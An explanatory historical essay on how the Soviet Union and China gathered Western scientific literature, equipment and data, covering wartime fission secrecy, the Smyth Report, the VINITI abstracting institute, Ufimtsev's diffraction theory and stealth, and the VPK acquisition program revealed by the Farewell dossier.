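# How Closed States Collect the Open Technical Literature and Trade of Democracies

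## Why open technical information is worth collecting

Scientific and technical intelligence is the organised collection and analysis of foreign science and technology for a state's own use. Spies supply some of it, but much of the rest comes from open sources, meaning material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as journals, patents, public reports and conference talks. Both democracies and dictatorships collect this way, but the exchange is lopsided when one side routinely publishes its research and the other controls what its scientists publish and whom they meet.

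The Soviet Union is the classic case. Material from the Congressional Research Service (1982) dates the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology to at least the 1930s and describes a national program approved at the highest levels of party and government. Many details of the program became known through the Farewell dossier, about 4,000 KGB documents that a Soviet colonel passed to France. China has also built a large collection system. American AI models are among the newest targets. A rival can use their outputs to train another model, a technique called distillation.

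### The asymmetry

A Soviet institute around 1980 could subscribe to American journals, order copies of American patents, send people to a trade show and, within limits, buy the equipment on display. Americans could get much less of this from the Soviet Union. Frank Carlucci, then deputy secretary of defense, complained that scientific exchanges between the two countries had mostly not been reciprocal. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network abroad to a "gigantic vacuum cleaner" for formulas, patents, blueprints and know-how. Both remarks appear in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), an expert panel's report on the case for controlling scientific communication.

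More science flowed from the United States to the Soviet Union than came back, but the National Academies panel thought this was consistent with American science being generally more advanced. Part of the imbalance arose because the United States had more work worth reading. The panel also noted that openness gave Americans access to Soviet work in many key areas.

The Pentagon cleared even its own white paper on Soviet collecting, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), for unlimited public distribution. Six years later, two Chinese intelligence veterans listed it as a reference in *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (Huo and Wang, 1991), their manual for people who collect foreign defence technology. The manual was also unclassified, and an English translation is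 now online, so closed states publish things too, though far fewer.

Huo and Wang call documents the most fundamental source of technical information, and the one scientists like best, because they are cheap, plentiful, and easy to store and search. Documents are harder to put to use than talk or physical samples, but both of those have drawbacks. Talk is fresher, since Huo and Wang estimate that two to three years generally pass between a partial result and its appearance in print, and a speaker can answer questions and supply details that papers leave out. But people forget what they hear, nobody can search it, and chances to hear it come more or less at random. A physical sample is concrete and testable, but expensive.

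Nobody has measured well how much intelligence comes from open sources, though their low cost is better established. A CIA article cites surveys that put open sources at between 35 and 95 percent of the intelligence the US government uses, for roughly 1 percent of the intelligence budget. A range that wide suggests that the surveys measured different things. The Chinese manual gives a figure of 80 percent or more, in a passage that Information Security News reproduced in December 2000, but attributes it to unnamed foreign estimates, so the figure adds little evidence.

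### Four classes of material

The first class is public material. American law defines it carefully because the definition sets the limit of export control, the legal requirement for government permission before goods, software or technical data go abroad. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Open subscriptions, public libraries, public websites, and conferences and trade shows that interested people can generally attend all qualify. So does a manuscript submitted to a journal, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. The rule has narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine tool produce firearm parts. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*, a guide for researchers, adds issued patents and qualifying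 fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Patents are public by design, since the inventor discloses how the invention works in return for a temporary monopoly. A foreign weapons laboratory can read any of this material without breaking an export rule.

The second class is unclassified but restricted material. Some of it is proprietary, such as process sheets or source code that a company keeps to itself. Some of it is export-controlled, often because it is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. The National Academies panel explained that the American controls cover technical data passed to a foreign national in conversation as well as in writing.

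Classified material, the third class, is simpler to describe. The government bars all unauthorised access to it.

The fourth class is physical goods, from a single chip to a whole production line. Goods can be freely saleable, licensed or forbidden, so they overlap with the other three classes. They still belong in a separate class because engineers can take them apart and copy the design, or a factory can use them in production.

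### Three ways of obtaining it

A collector can lawfully read technical literature and buy equipment. The National Academies panel's list of overt channels includes direct equipment purchases, licences, joint ventures, trade shows, academic exchanges, the open literature and the sale of "turn-key" plants, which the seller hands over ready to run.

A collector can also deceive people in trade. The Office of the Secretary of Defense described falsified licences, misleading descriptions of equipment, dummy firms and false end users, who are named as the buyers on paper but are not the real ones. The manufacturers were rarely complicit and were often victims. Collectors also use spies, such as William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft who worked for Polish intelligence between 1978 and 1981.

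The class of material did not determine the method of collection. Officers of the KGB and the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) gathered papers from open radar and optics conferences, while private brokers outside the intelligence services smuggled controlled machines for a commission. Goods could also move from one class to another when export rules changed. Before 1980, the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material of integrated circuits, without violating any export control. After Western governments restricted the sale, it continued to obtain the silicon through illegal diversions.

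"Harvesting" foreign technology includes both lawful acts and crimes, and accounts of it often don't distinguish between them. The white paper's opening sentence describes a campaign to acquire technology "illegally and legally", and many of its totals don't separate the two. The distinction matters for policy because a government can prosecute smugglers and expel spies without restricting research, but it has no similar remedy against someone who subscribes to a journal. To keep a published paper from that subscriber, it would have to keep the paper from nearly all readers.

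### From a paper to a capability

Turning a published result into a working weapon or product takes further work. Someone first has to find and obtain the paper, which can be slow. Huo and Wang estimated that an openly issued publication of the US Congress took about a year to arrive through China's state importer of publications, two to three months through an institution with an office overseas, and two to three weeks through one document company. Someone then has to translate it into the reader's language and into terms the engineers can use.

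The next step is matching the information to a need. Huo and Wang use the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's definition of intelligence as the knowledge required to understand a particular problem. On this view, a library holds only information, which becomes intelligence when it helps someone understand a problem. As an example, they say a weapons engineer would not even want to read a report on municipal development from the RAND Corporation, the American research institute.

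After that, a laboratory has to reproduce the result, and finally an industry has to manufacture the product in quantity and to a consistent standard. The Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that the Soviets were sound in basic research and applied science but weak in the later steps of designing, testing and integrating advanced systems and engineering devices for mass production. If that is right, Western test equipment and machine tools met a need that more Western journals could not have met.

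### Tacit knowledge

Outsiders tend to underestimate how hard the reproducing step is. In the standard study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new gas laser, the TEA laser, after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed the five North American laboratories that had helped them. The literature on the laser was considerable by then, but Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders or taken in someone from a laboratory that had one.

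The details missing from the papers could be quite simple. Collins described one to Physics Today in its *Q&A* (2021). The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor joined to the laser's top electrode by a line. A builder with only the diagram would stand the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. That lead was too long. A longer wire has more inductance, so it resists sudden changes of current more strongly, and this laser needs a very quick pulse. The finished machine therefore did not lase. Anyone who had seen a working one knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode.

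This kind of know-how, which people acquire by practice and documents do not fully convey, is called tacit knowledge. The people who have it may not know what they have. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

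This evidence comes from one unreliable device and a dozen laboratories, and the barrier was probably at its highest when Collins studied it. He noted that a later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, far more detail than the early papers had, although its American readers still began by telephoning the authors. A lack of tacit knowledge can also delay the more advanced side. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) found that Western physicists had only just repeated twenty-year-old Russian measurements of sapphire, and he attributed part of the delay to missing know-how.

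An open society can still lose know-how, because visits, telephone calls and job moves are open channels too. If know-how travels with people, a long stay in a good laboratory may be more useful to a collector than many of its papers. The National Academies panel was especially concerned about the know-how that visitors gain by working on American research projects for long periods.

### Absorptive capacity

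A reader's ability to use technical information matters as much as the quality of the source. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) named this ability and defined it as a firm's capacity to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who did not.

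Firms build this capacity partly as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing, and partly by paying for it directly, for instance by sending staff for advanced training. It accumulates over time, so a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to enter it later. It also has to be spread across the firm, because one expert who follows the foreign journals does little good if his colleagues cannot understand what he brings them.

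Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies, so applying their idea to states is an analogy, but a fairly safe one, since Huo and Wang came to much the same view from three decades of Chinese practice. They wrote that how much a user gets out of a source depends to a great extent on his background knowledge, and that specialists who are not good enough may be unable to analyze a captured or purchased sample at all. Collection therefore cannot replace a research base at home, and a backward rival may gain very little from reading, while one already close behind has the most to gain.

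Many scholars of international relations have assumed that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can catch up cheaply on the leaders' research. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, reject this for modern weapons. They argue that military technology has grown so much more complex that the best systems have become harder to copy, despite globalisation and better communications. They cite the British-German naval rivalry of 1890 to 1915 and China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the argument in *Correspondence*, in the same journal, and it remains in dispute.

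### Two claims about openness

One claim is that openness helps rivals arm themselves. A state that reads its competitor's results avoids dead ends and saves the time and money it would have needed to get those results itself, which it can then spend on something else. The 1985 white paper said that Western nations were "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup". It proposed measures that included screening sensitive government information out of public databases, but conceded that this might also hold back American research.

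That concession leads to the other claim, that openness is a source of the open side's lead. The National Academies panel said that science advances because researchers everywhere can use earlier findings and criticise new ones. Controls hinder this, slow the passage of results into a country's own industry and weapons, and make it harder for universities to train the next generation. The panel preferred what it called "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy.

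A paper may help a rival this year and also help its author's country for the next twenty. Judging which effect is larger requires evidence of how far rivals got with the open material they collected, and of how much research democracies lost when they tried to close a channel.

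## Fission papers, Soviet abstracting and American reading of Soviet journals, 1940 to 1971

In 1939 a handful of physicists tried to keep a line of open research from the dictatorships, before any government had asked them to. Researchers had just discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the result could be a self-sustaining chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart uses the physicists' letters and later interviews to reconstruct what followed.

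### Silence about fission

Szilard and his friends proposed that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark keep submitting papers to journals to record each author's claim to priority. The journals would delay printing them, and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and the group at Columbia University asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They had already reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, and they doubted that everyone else would keep quiet. Because of a mistaken American press release, they also believed the important news was out. In April 1939 *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

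The plan revived in 1940, as Germany overran France. The U.S. government still would not act, and at one of its meetings in April an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Berkeley on the production of neptunium, a step toward plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee was deciding what American journals could publish on the subject. It released the harmless papers and sent the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish those eventually with their original dates.

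Two of the withheld results were especially valuable. At Columbia, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons enough to sustain the reaction. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Soviet scientists didn't seriously consider carbon at first either. Louis Turner at Princeton predicted that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In Weart's view, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it.

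The silence came too late to hide the basic idea. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist V. A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise work on atomic weapons. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), he based his case for a chain reaction on numerous recent papers, most of them published abroad.

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, both students of the physicist Igor Kurchatov, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Two years later Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, saw some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary article. He wrote to Kurchatov that a chain reaction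 with fast neutrons might be possible, and the Nuclear Museum describes pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb that worked like a gun. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin.

Flerov's own discovery had also drawn no American response. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov, later said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was under way. The remark comes third-hand, from JF Ptak Science Books quoting a book by the American physicist Herbert York, and Golovin was looking back on a success when he made it.

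How much the letters changed is unclear, because by the time the Soviet State Defense Committee ordered uranium work to resume in September 1942, Stalin also had intelligence reports on the Anglo-American project. In a note to a wartime letter from Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, an archivist credits both the scientists' prodding and the spies. The resulting program was small, and Kurchatov was still pleading for more support.

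Flerov inferred from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but he could not learn from their absence that carbon worked as a moderator or that plutonium was the easier route. He could draw the inference only because he had published in the field and knew what papers to expect. The Americans probably gained more than they lost by withholding the papers, since they revealed only the existence of a project that spies were going to report anyway and kept secret the results that would have saved a rival the most work.

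### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the second atomic bomb fell, the US government published an account of how it had made the bombs. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the early stages of the project, wrote the account. The Nuclear Museum's *Smyth Report* gives the publication date.

The scientists and the army wanted the book for different reasons. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed, and he addressed the engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to everyone else. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear limit on what its members could say in public. His representatives drew up the first rules for declassifying information about nuclear weapons to decide what the book could include. The rules allowed a general account,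 including which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, but kept back the technical details. Groves thought that rivals could piece together the general account from newspapers. Some critics replied at the time that the general account was the valuable part, because anyone who knew which methods to pursue would discover the details in the process.

Smyth had prepared the book under heavy secrecy. In June 1945 he asked the director of Princeton University Press to rent his printing plant to the government without its printers, who had no clearance. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* gives the planned run as 5,000 Top Secret copies. The army eventually made about 1,000 copies by another process, and the Press published a public edition in September.

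The Princeton edition left out a sentence in the army version saying that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the big reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from operating. Poisoning happens when fission products build up in a reactor and hinder further fission, so the sentence was a useful warning to anyone designing such a reactor. Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet the sentence appears word for word in their Russian version. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who studied the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had compared the texts in great detail. That comparison would have shown which fact the Americans regretted printing. The British edition of 1945 and a US government reprint of 1947 both kept the sentence, so it remained in circulation despite the deletion.

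In *Comparative Survey of Soviet and US Access to Published Information*, published in the CIA's internal journal in 1957, Joseph Becker judged that Washington had given away too much. He thought the report would let an expert avoid dead ends in expensive atomic research. He said there was "positive evidence" that the Soviets had used it to set up their own program, but did not describe the evidence. He made a similar complaint about the 26 volumes in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published most of America's wartime radar research between 1947 and 1950.

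Nobody can say how many months the Smyth Report saved, partly because Soviet spies were also supplying secret material on the subject. But a published book could reach people whom no intelligence service would trust with a spy's report. The Russian translation seems to have circulated widely. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had the report for two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it to a circle of prisoners in a Moscow jail. One of them, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, filled in the parts he had forgotten.

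### VINITI

The Soviet Union needed a permanent organisation to handle ordinary journals, which arrived by the thousand in dozens of languages. Its Academy of Sciences founded one in 1952, the All-Union Institute for Scientific and Technical Information, known by its Russian initials as VINITI. Soviet leaders believed their engineers were wasting effort because they read too little. The premier, Nikolai Bulganin, complained in 1955 that some institutes had spent considerable time and money creating things that the foreign press had already described.

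VINITI's director, A. I. Mikhailov, described its work to a foreign audience after about five years of operation, in *On the Functioning of the All-Union Institute for Scientific and Technical Information*. He reported that VINITI took in 12,250 foreign periodicals in 1957 and that its readers covered 50 languages and material from 88 countries. Its main product, the *Abstracts Journal*, had grown from four subject series in 1953 to thirteen. The journal's output rose from 107,890 entries in its first two years to 455,000 in 1957 alone.

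VINITI acquired a journal by subscription or exchange, and staff sorted it by language. They marked each article for one or more subject offices, wrote the author's name in Russian letters and prepared an index card. If the institute had two copies of the journal, they clipped the article from one; otherwise they photographed it. An editor then sent the article to a specialist, usually a working scientist outside the permanent staff, to write the abstract. Prominent academicians supervised the series, and A. N. Kolmogorov sat on the board for mathematics.

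An average abstract could fill no more than one double-spaced page. It had to give the purpose, method and results of the work, with the actual numbers, and convert all measurements to metric. An engineer could decide from the abstract alone whether to order a photocopy of a foreign paper. VINITI sent out about 400,000 photocopies in 1957.

Mikhailov said that abstracts were printed four to six months after a journal arrived. That may have been an underestimate, since a later paper he co-wrote gave eight to nine months for 1960. For urgent subjects VINITI issued bulletins called *Express Information*, which could come out very quickly. Becker found one from 9 February 1956 with an illustrated article on the computers of SAGE, the American air-defence system, based on the 30 January issue of *Aviation Week*.

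About 80 percent of the foreign journals that VINITI screened came from American and British sources, according to Becker. The *Abstracts Journal* was public, and about 30 countries subscribed to VINITI's publications. Chinese specialists also studied VINITI's model. *Sources and Techniques*, the collection manual by Huo and Wang, lists a 1980 Chinese translation of a book by Mikhailov among its references.

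The best outside assessment is Parrott (1981), *Information Transfer in Soviet Science and Engineering*, a RAND Corporation study funded by the Pentagon's research agency. Parrott thought the abstracts were excellent and their coverage comparable to that of the best Western services. By 1975 the delay was down to 3.8 months. In a survey of Moscow scientists and engineers, no more than 8 percent were dissatisfied with the abstracts and similar guides, but 70 percent were dissatisfied with the supply of the papers themselves.

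One reason was political. Copying machines could reproduce banned novels as well as physics articles, so buying one required authorisation from the Ministry of Internal Affairs, and local laboratories had too few. VINITI also reprinted about 500 foreign journals from cover to cover, but the secret police first cut out anything that looked subversive, and the process added six months or more. Hard currency was also scarce. In the late 1960s two senior VINITI officials estimated that the country was buying only about half of the foreign scientific and technical books on sale each year.

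These delays appear in Soviet scientists' citations. In physical chemistry during the mid-1960s, the foreign papers they cited were on average only about four months older than the Soviet ones. In optics the gap was four and a half years. Authors published in outlying cities cited foreign work half as often, relative to Soviet work, as those published in the main scientific centres. Parrott noted that American policymakers often assumed the Soviet Union immediately absorbed whatever the United States published. That assumption was nearly true for some fields but badly wrong for others. Defence-related documents obtained illegally went through a separate institute and are part of the history of the VPK, the commission that directed Soviet acquisition.

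### American reading of Soviet work

Meanwhile, the Americans were expanding their own reading of Soviet publications. The Library of Congress received 8,250 Soviet items in 1953 and 19,000 in 1956, and its exchange partners in the Soviet Union grew from 3 to 133 in four years. The CIA's Foreign Documents Division examined more than 15,000 Soviet newspapers, periodicals and books in a year. According to Becker, open sources supplied roughly 75 to 90 percent of what the United States knew about the Soviet bloc's economy, science and geography. The CIA also put the 1951 Moscow telephone directory on punched cards and re-sorted it by address, because Russians on important research projects often lived together for security reasons.

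Soviet law, however, classified about half of the scientific and technical papers that dealt with defence or new industrial processes. Anyone could buy large-scale maps in the United States, but they were usually unavailable in the Soviet Union. Committees in Washington had spent ten years looking for a way to deny American publications to the Soviets alone, and had not found one. The intelligence agencies therefore put less effort into withholding American publications and more into getting and reading Soviet ones.

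American readers still missed useful Soviet work. One Soviet paper that applied mathematics to a problem in electronics was available in the United States, but nobody found it in time. Becker thought it could have saved considerable experimental work. In June 1957, the Soviet magazine *Radio* printed the frequencies of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which was launched that October. It gave them as about 20 and 40 megacycles so that amateurs could listen in. *Soviet Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence*, a formerly secret American article on the value of such magazines, opens with this announcement.

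After Sputnik the volume kept rising. In the history *Sailing the Sea of OSINT in the Information Age*, CIA analyst Mercado quotes an insider of the early 1960s who believed that open sources probably supplied most of the information behind military intelligence on the Soviet Union. By the end of the decade another insider described a "tidal wave" of print that threatened to swamp the agencies. Much of what the translators handled was routine. An index of translations released by the CIA (1983) includes a 16-page X-ray study of lead-calcium alloys and a monograph on teaching machines to analyse Russian sentences. There is no record of how many such translations anyone used, so the famous successes are weak evidence of how useful a typical translation was.

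### Ufimtsev and stealth

The most famous success began with *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962), a book published in Moscow that gave a method for calculating how metal objects with sharp edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated it in 1971 and approved the translation for unlimited public distribution, so a Soviet reader could in principle have ordered the American version.

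When a radar wave strikes a metal surface, it makes electric currents flow there, and those currents send out the waves that return to the radar. The standard approximation, called physical optics, treats each lit patch of the surface as part of an endless flat mirror. In the units Ufimtsev used, the current density on the patch is

**j**₀ = (c/2π) **n** × **H**₀

where c is the speed of light, **n** is the direction pointing straight out of the surface, and **H**₀ is the magnetic field of the incoming wave. On the shadowed side the current is taken to be zero.

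This is wrong near an edge, because the surface there is nothing like an endless mirror. Ufimtsev wrote the true current as **j**₀ + **j**₁, where **j**₁ is the extra current caused by edges, bends and curvature. Near an edge, **j**₁ is substantial only within about a wavelength, but it radiates too. He did not need a formula for **j**₁, since mathematicians had already solved the scattering problem exactly for an infinite wedge. He could subtract the part due to **j**₀ from their solution to get the edge's contribution. Close up, a real object's edge looks much like a wedge's, so he could break a complicated body into flat faces and edges, calculate each one's contribution, and add them together. For greater accuracy, he also included waves that travel from one edge and scatter again at another.

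The method works when the object is much larger than the wavelength, as an aircraft is for most radars. Exact solutions existed only for simple shapes such as spheres, and Ufimtsev noted that direct numerical methods became ineffective for objects that large.

The edge contribution is usually a small correction, but for a stealth aircraft it can make up most of the radar return. A flat panel reflects radar strongly in one direction, so a designer can tilt it to send that reflection away from the radar. The weak signal that still returns comes largely from the edges, which physical optics leaves out. Designers relying on physical optics alone would have had to build and measure two shapes to tell reliably which was better. L. A. Vaynshteyn had pointed out in the foreword to Ufimtsev's book that the extra currents supply the main part of the scattered field in some cases.

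Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, recognized that the theory was useful. According to *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a page on a personal website, Overholser turned it into a computer program within months of reading it. That timing needs better support, but the theory's importance to Lockheed does not depend on it. *Physical theory of diffraction*, from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, credits the theory with a central role in stealth design at Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division. Ben Rich, who oversaw the resulting F-117 there, called the work "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology." Northrop used the same theory for the B-2 bomber.

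Why the Soviet Union did not develop stealth aircraft first is less well documented. According to MiGFlug's *The Soviet Scientist Who Accidentally Gave America Stealth*, on a commercial aviation site, the Soviet military saw no weapons value in the book and so allowed its publication. Vaynshteyn's foreword recommended the results as being of interest for radar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the book looked like pure abstract physics. Soviet readers may well have seen a better way to predict the radar echo from an existing object without thinking of using the equations to design an aircraft.

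Soviet engineers had the book in their own language nine years before the American translation, but it was Lockheed that used it to make the first stealth aircraft. Lockheed had people who could turn the equations into a design program, and it could build the resulting designs. Earlier, the Soviet Union had gained from an American publication, the Smyth Report. It already had physicists able to follow the report and a government prepared to pay for reactors and separation plants, so a general description was far more useful there than in a country with neither.

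## The Soviet acquisition program revealed by the Farewell documents

A Soviet weapons designer could learn from VINITI's abstracts that an American machine existed and roughly what it did. To get the machine itself, or the manual its maker kept private, he applied to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which turned designers' requests into national collection lists.

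Western governments learned how the lists worked largely from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, the KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. The fullest public description is the 1985 white paper, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense issued without naming its sources or writers. The writers probably worked at the CIA. Robert Gates, who then ran the agency's analytical branch, told one recipient in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that he might "find the graphics and style familiar". The white paper's totals need some caution, because the Pentagon was campaigning for tighter export controls and much of its evidence came from Soviet officials' reports on their own success. The account of the procedure is easier to trust, because the white paper reproduces the contents of individual orders.

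### From a designer's request to a delivery

The VPK's members were the ministers in charge of aviation, missiles, radar, electronics, shipbuilding, nuclear weapons and the other main defence industries. They supervised every Soviet weapons project and also directed the search for the foreign technology they wanted.

Institutes and design bureaus often searched foreign scientific and industrial literature for advances they could use, then requested whatever the literature left out. They also looked abroad because Soviet rules required them to compare each major project with the best Western technology before it could be approved.

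The VPK collected requests from twelve industries. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, a press report on the white paper, likened it to a Sears catalog store for the Soviet high command. In ranking the requests, the VPK considered how badly a particular weapons program needed the item and how many other programs could use it, according to CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*. An approved request, called a requirement, carried a priority code, a spending limit and the name of the agency that was to fill it. Some requirements also named the Western firm, or even the person, that had the item.

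The VPK allowed more than 50,000 rubles, roughly $140,000 in 1980 purchasing power, for papers on the control system of the American space shuttle, more than 200,000 rubles for research on missile defence, and more than 1.25 million for a MK 46 torpedo. Altogether it reserved about half a billion rubles a year, or $1.4 billion, for single items and documents, though actual spending may have been lower.

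In one requirement from the early 1980s, the Soviet electronics ministry sought an American machine for testing computer memory chips, made by Fairchild's Xincom business. The VPK coded the requirement B-I, for items that would substantially cut the time and cost of producing new weapons. A-I, the code for the most critical needs, went to a request for cruise missile memory components. The VPK asked for a sample of the tester and its documentation, set a spending limit of apparently 4.5 million rubles, and assigned the job jointly to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB. The collectors got the tester, and Soviet engineers copied its design concepts into their own machine, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought saved several hundred man-years of work. The original could also help them copy Western chips.

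In an older requirement from the mid-1970s, the radio ministry, which built the country's large computers, asked for technical documents on three models of the IBM 370, operating system data from 1974 or later, and information about IBM's next projects. The VPK assigned the requirement to the KGB and listed IBM as the source. Soviet engineers copied the architecture of the 370 and the earlier 360 for their Ryad computers.

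Collectors sent what they obtained to a technical centre at the All-Union Institute for Inter-Industry Information, a defence counterpart to VINITI. The centre registered and assessed each item, then passed it to the ministries that could use it. Institutes and design bureaus had to report every month on what they had done with foreign material.

The VPK compiled the ministries' evaluations into a yearly report that gave the number of documents and samples received, requirements met and rubles saved. The report went to the head of the government and the party's Central Committee, with copies to the collecting agencies. The KGB could see from it which of its finds had been useful, but the report also gave everyone involved a reason to exaggerate. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers generally inflated savings to enhance their own role, although it thought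 the VPK's estimates were conservative.

### The collectors

Directorate T handled the KGB's scientific intelligence. Soviet leaders created it in 1970 from an older, smaller department, and it had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 served abroad in units called Line X, with some of the largest in Bonn, Cologne, London, New York, Tokyo and Vienna. Most were trained scientists or engineers, and they typically posed as science attachés, trade officials or members of academic exchanges.

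The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, gave the job of collecting technology to all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad rather than to a specialist branch of this kind. Some of them worked under cover at the Soviet airline or merchant fleet. For several weapons ministries, the GRU probably met at least twice as many requirements as the KGB. The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributed this to the GRU officers' bolder methods, better cover jobs and clearer understanding of what the ministries wanted.

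East European services took on some of the work, often in return for Soviet economic concessions. Polish, East German and Hungarian officers were among the most successful. Western companies tended to see them as less of a threat than Soviet officers, and some countries, including the United States, let them travel more freely.

The VPK also gave orders to civilian bodies. The Ministry of Foreign Trade tried to fill most of its requirements by open purchase. The Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations worked mainly through visits, conferences and published material. The State Committee for Science and Technology arranged scientific agreements with foreign governments and decided which legal purchases deserved scarce hard currency. CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) explained that when this last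 committee could not get something openly, it passed the job to Soviet intelligence. Closing a legal channel could therefore make an item slower, riskier or more expensive to obtain without ending the Soviet attempt to get it.

### Production equipment in bulk

A single chip tester lets engineers copy a design, but mass-producing chips takes many machines. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services obtained these through a trade diversion program apparently separate from the VPK's. In one year in the early 1970s they illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 diffusion furnaces, three circuit testers and ten mask aligners, which position the patterns printed on a chip. The next year they acquired 24 more crystal machines and 64 more furnaces. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the equipment was probably worth far more in total than the VPK's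 purchases.

The two programs overlapped in practice. Ministries applied to both, sometimes for the same product, and some officers worked in both. The trade ministry's Main Engineering and Technical Administration, which seems to have managed the diversions, grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983. Intelligence officers largely ran it.

Much of the buying went through Western businessmen. Richard Mueller, a West German, once had more than 75 firms in Europe and the United States and met his Soviet customers in Moscow. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, which American suppliers had sold to his front companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on the way.

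Mueller and traders like him arranged their own front companies, shipping and storage. Soviet officials had little contact with them in the West, so watching embassies would not have caught most of this trade. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that customs and export enforcement might do more against it than counterintelligence.

Soviet buyers also openly stationed "acceptance engineers" at Western factories, usually for a year or longer, to inspect goods made to their order. Some engineers used the time to steal production data. Working on the factory floor for so long also gave them a chance to pick up tacit knowledge.

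### Détente and the 1974 computer rules

Soviet collectors could visit American companies much more easily after President Richard Nixon began his policy of détente, or relaxation of tension. Washington and Moscow set up joint commissions on subjects such as agriculture, nuclear energy and computers, and from 1972 Soviet specialists toured American firms and laboratories. Gus Weiss described the visits from the White House side in *The Farewell Dossier*. He was an economist on the National Security Council staff who later planned the American response to Vetrov's documents, so he was writing partly about his own work.

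About a third of the 100 people in one Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leaders of the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to see a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which left the Defense Department no time to object. Weiss noted that the late request was legal and that Line X had studied the American rules to find this loophole.

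Bargaining could yield information too. In 1973 the Soviets offered to buy 50 Lockheed airliners if the company would build them a modern "aircraft city", and they made a similar offer to Boeing. Weiss believed they hoped to extract technical data from the competing bids.

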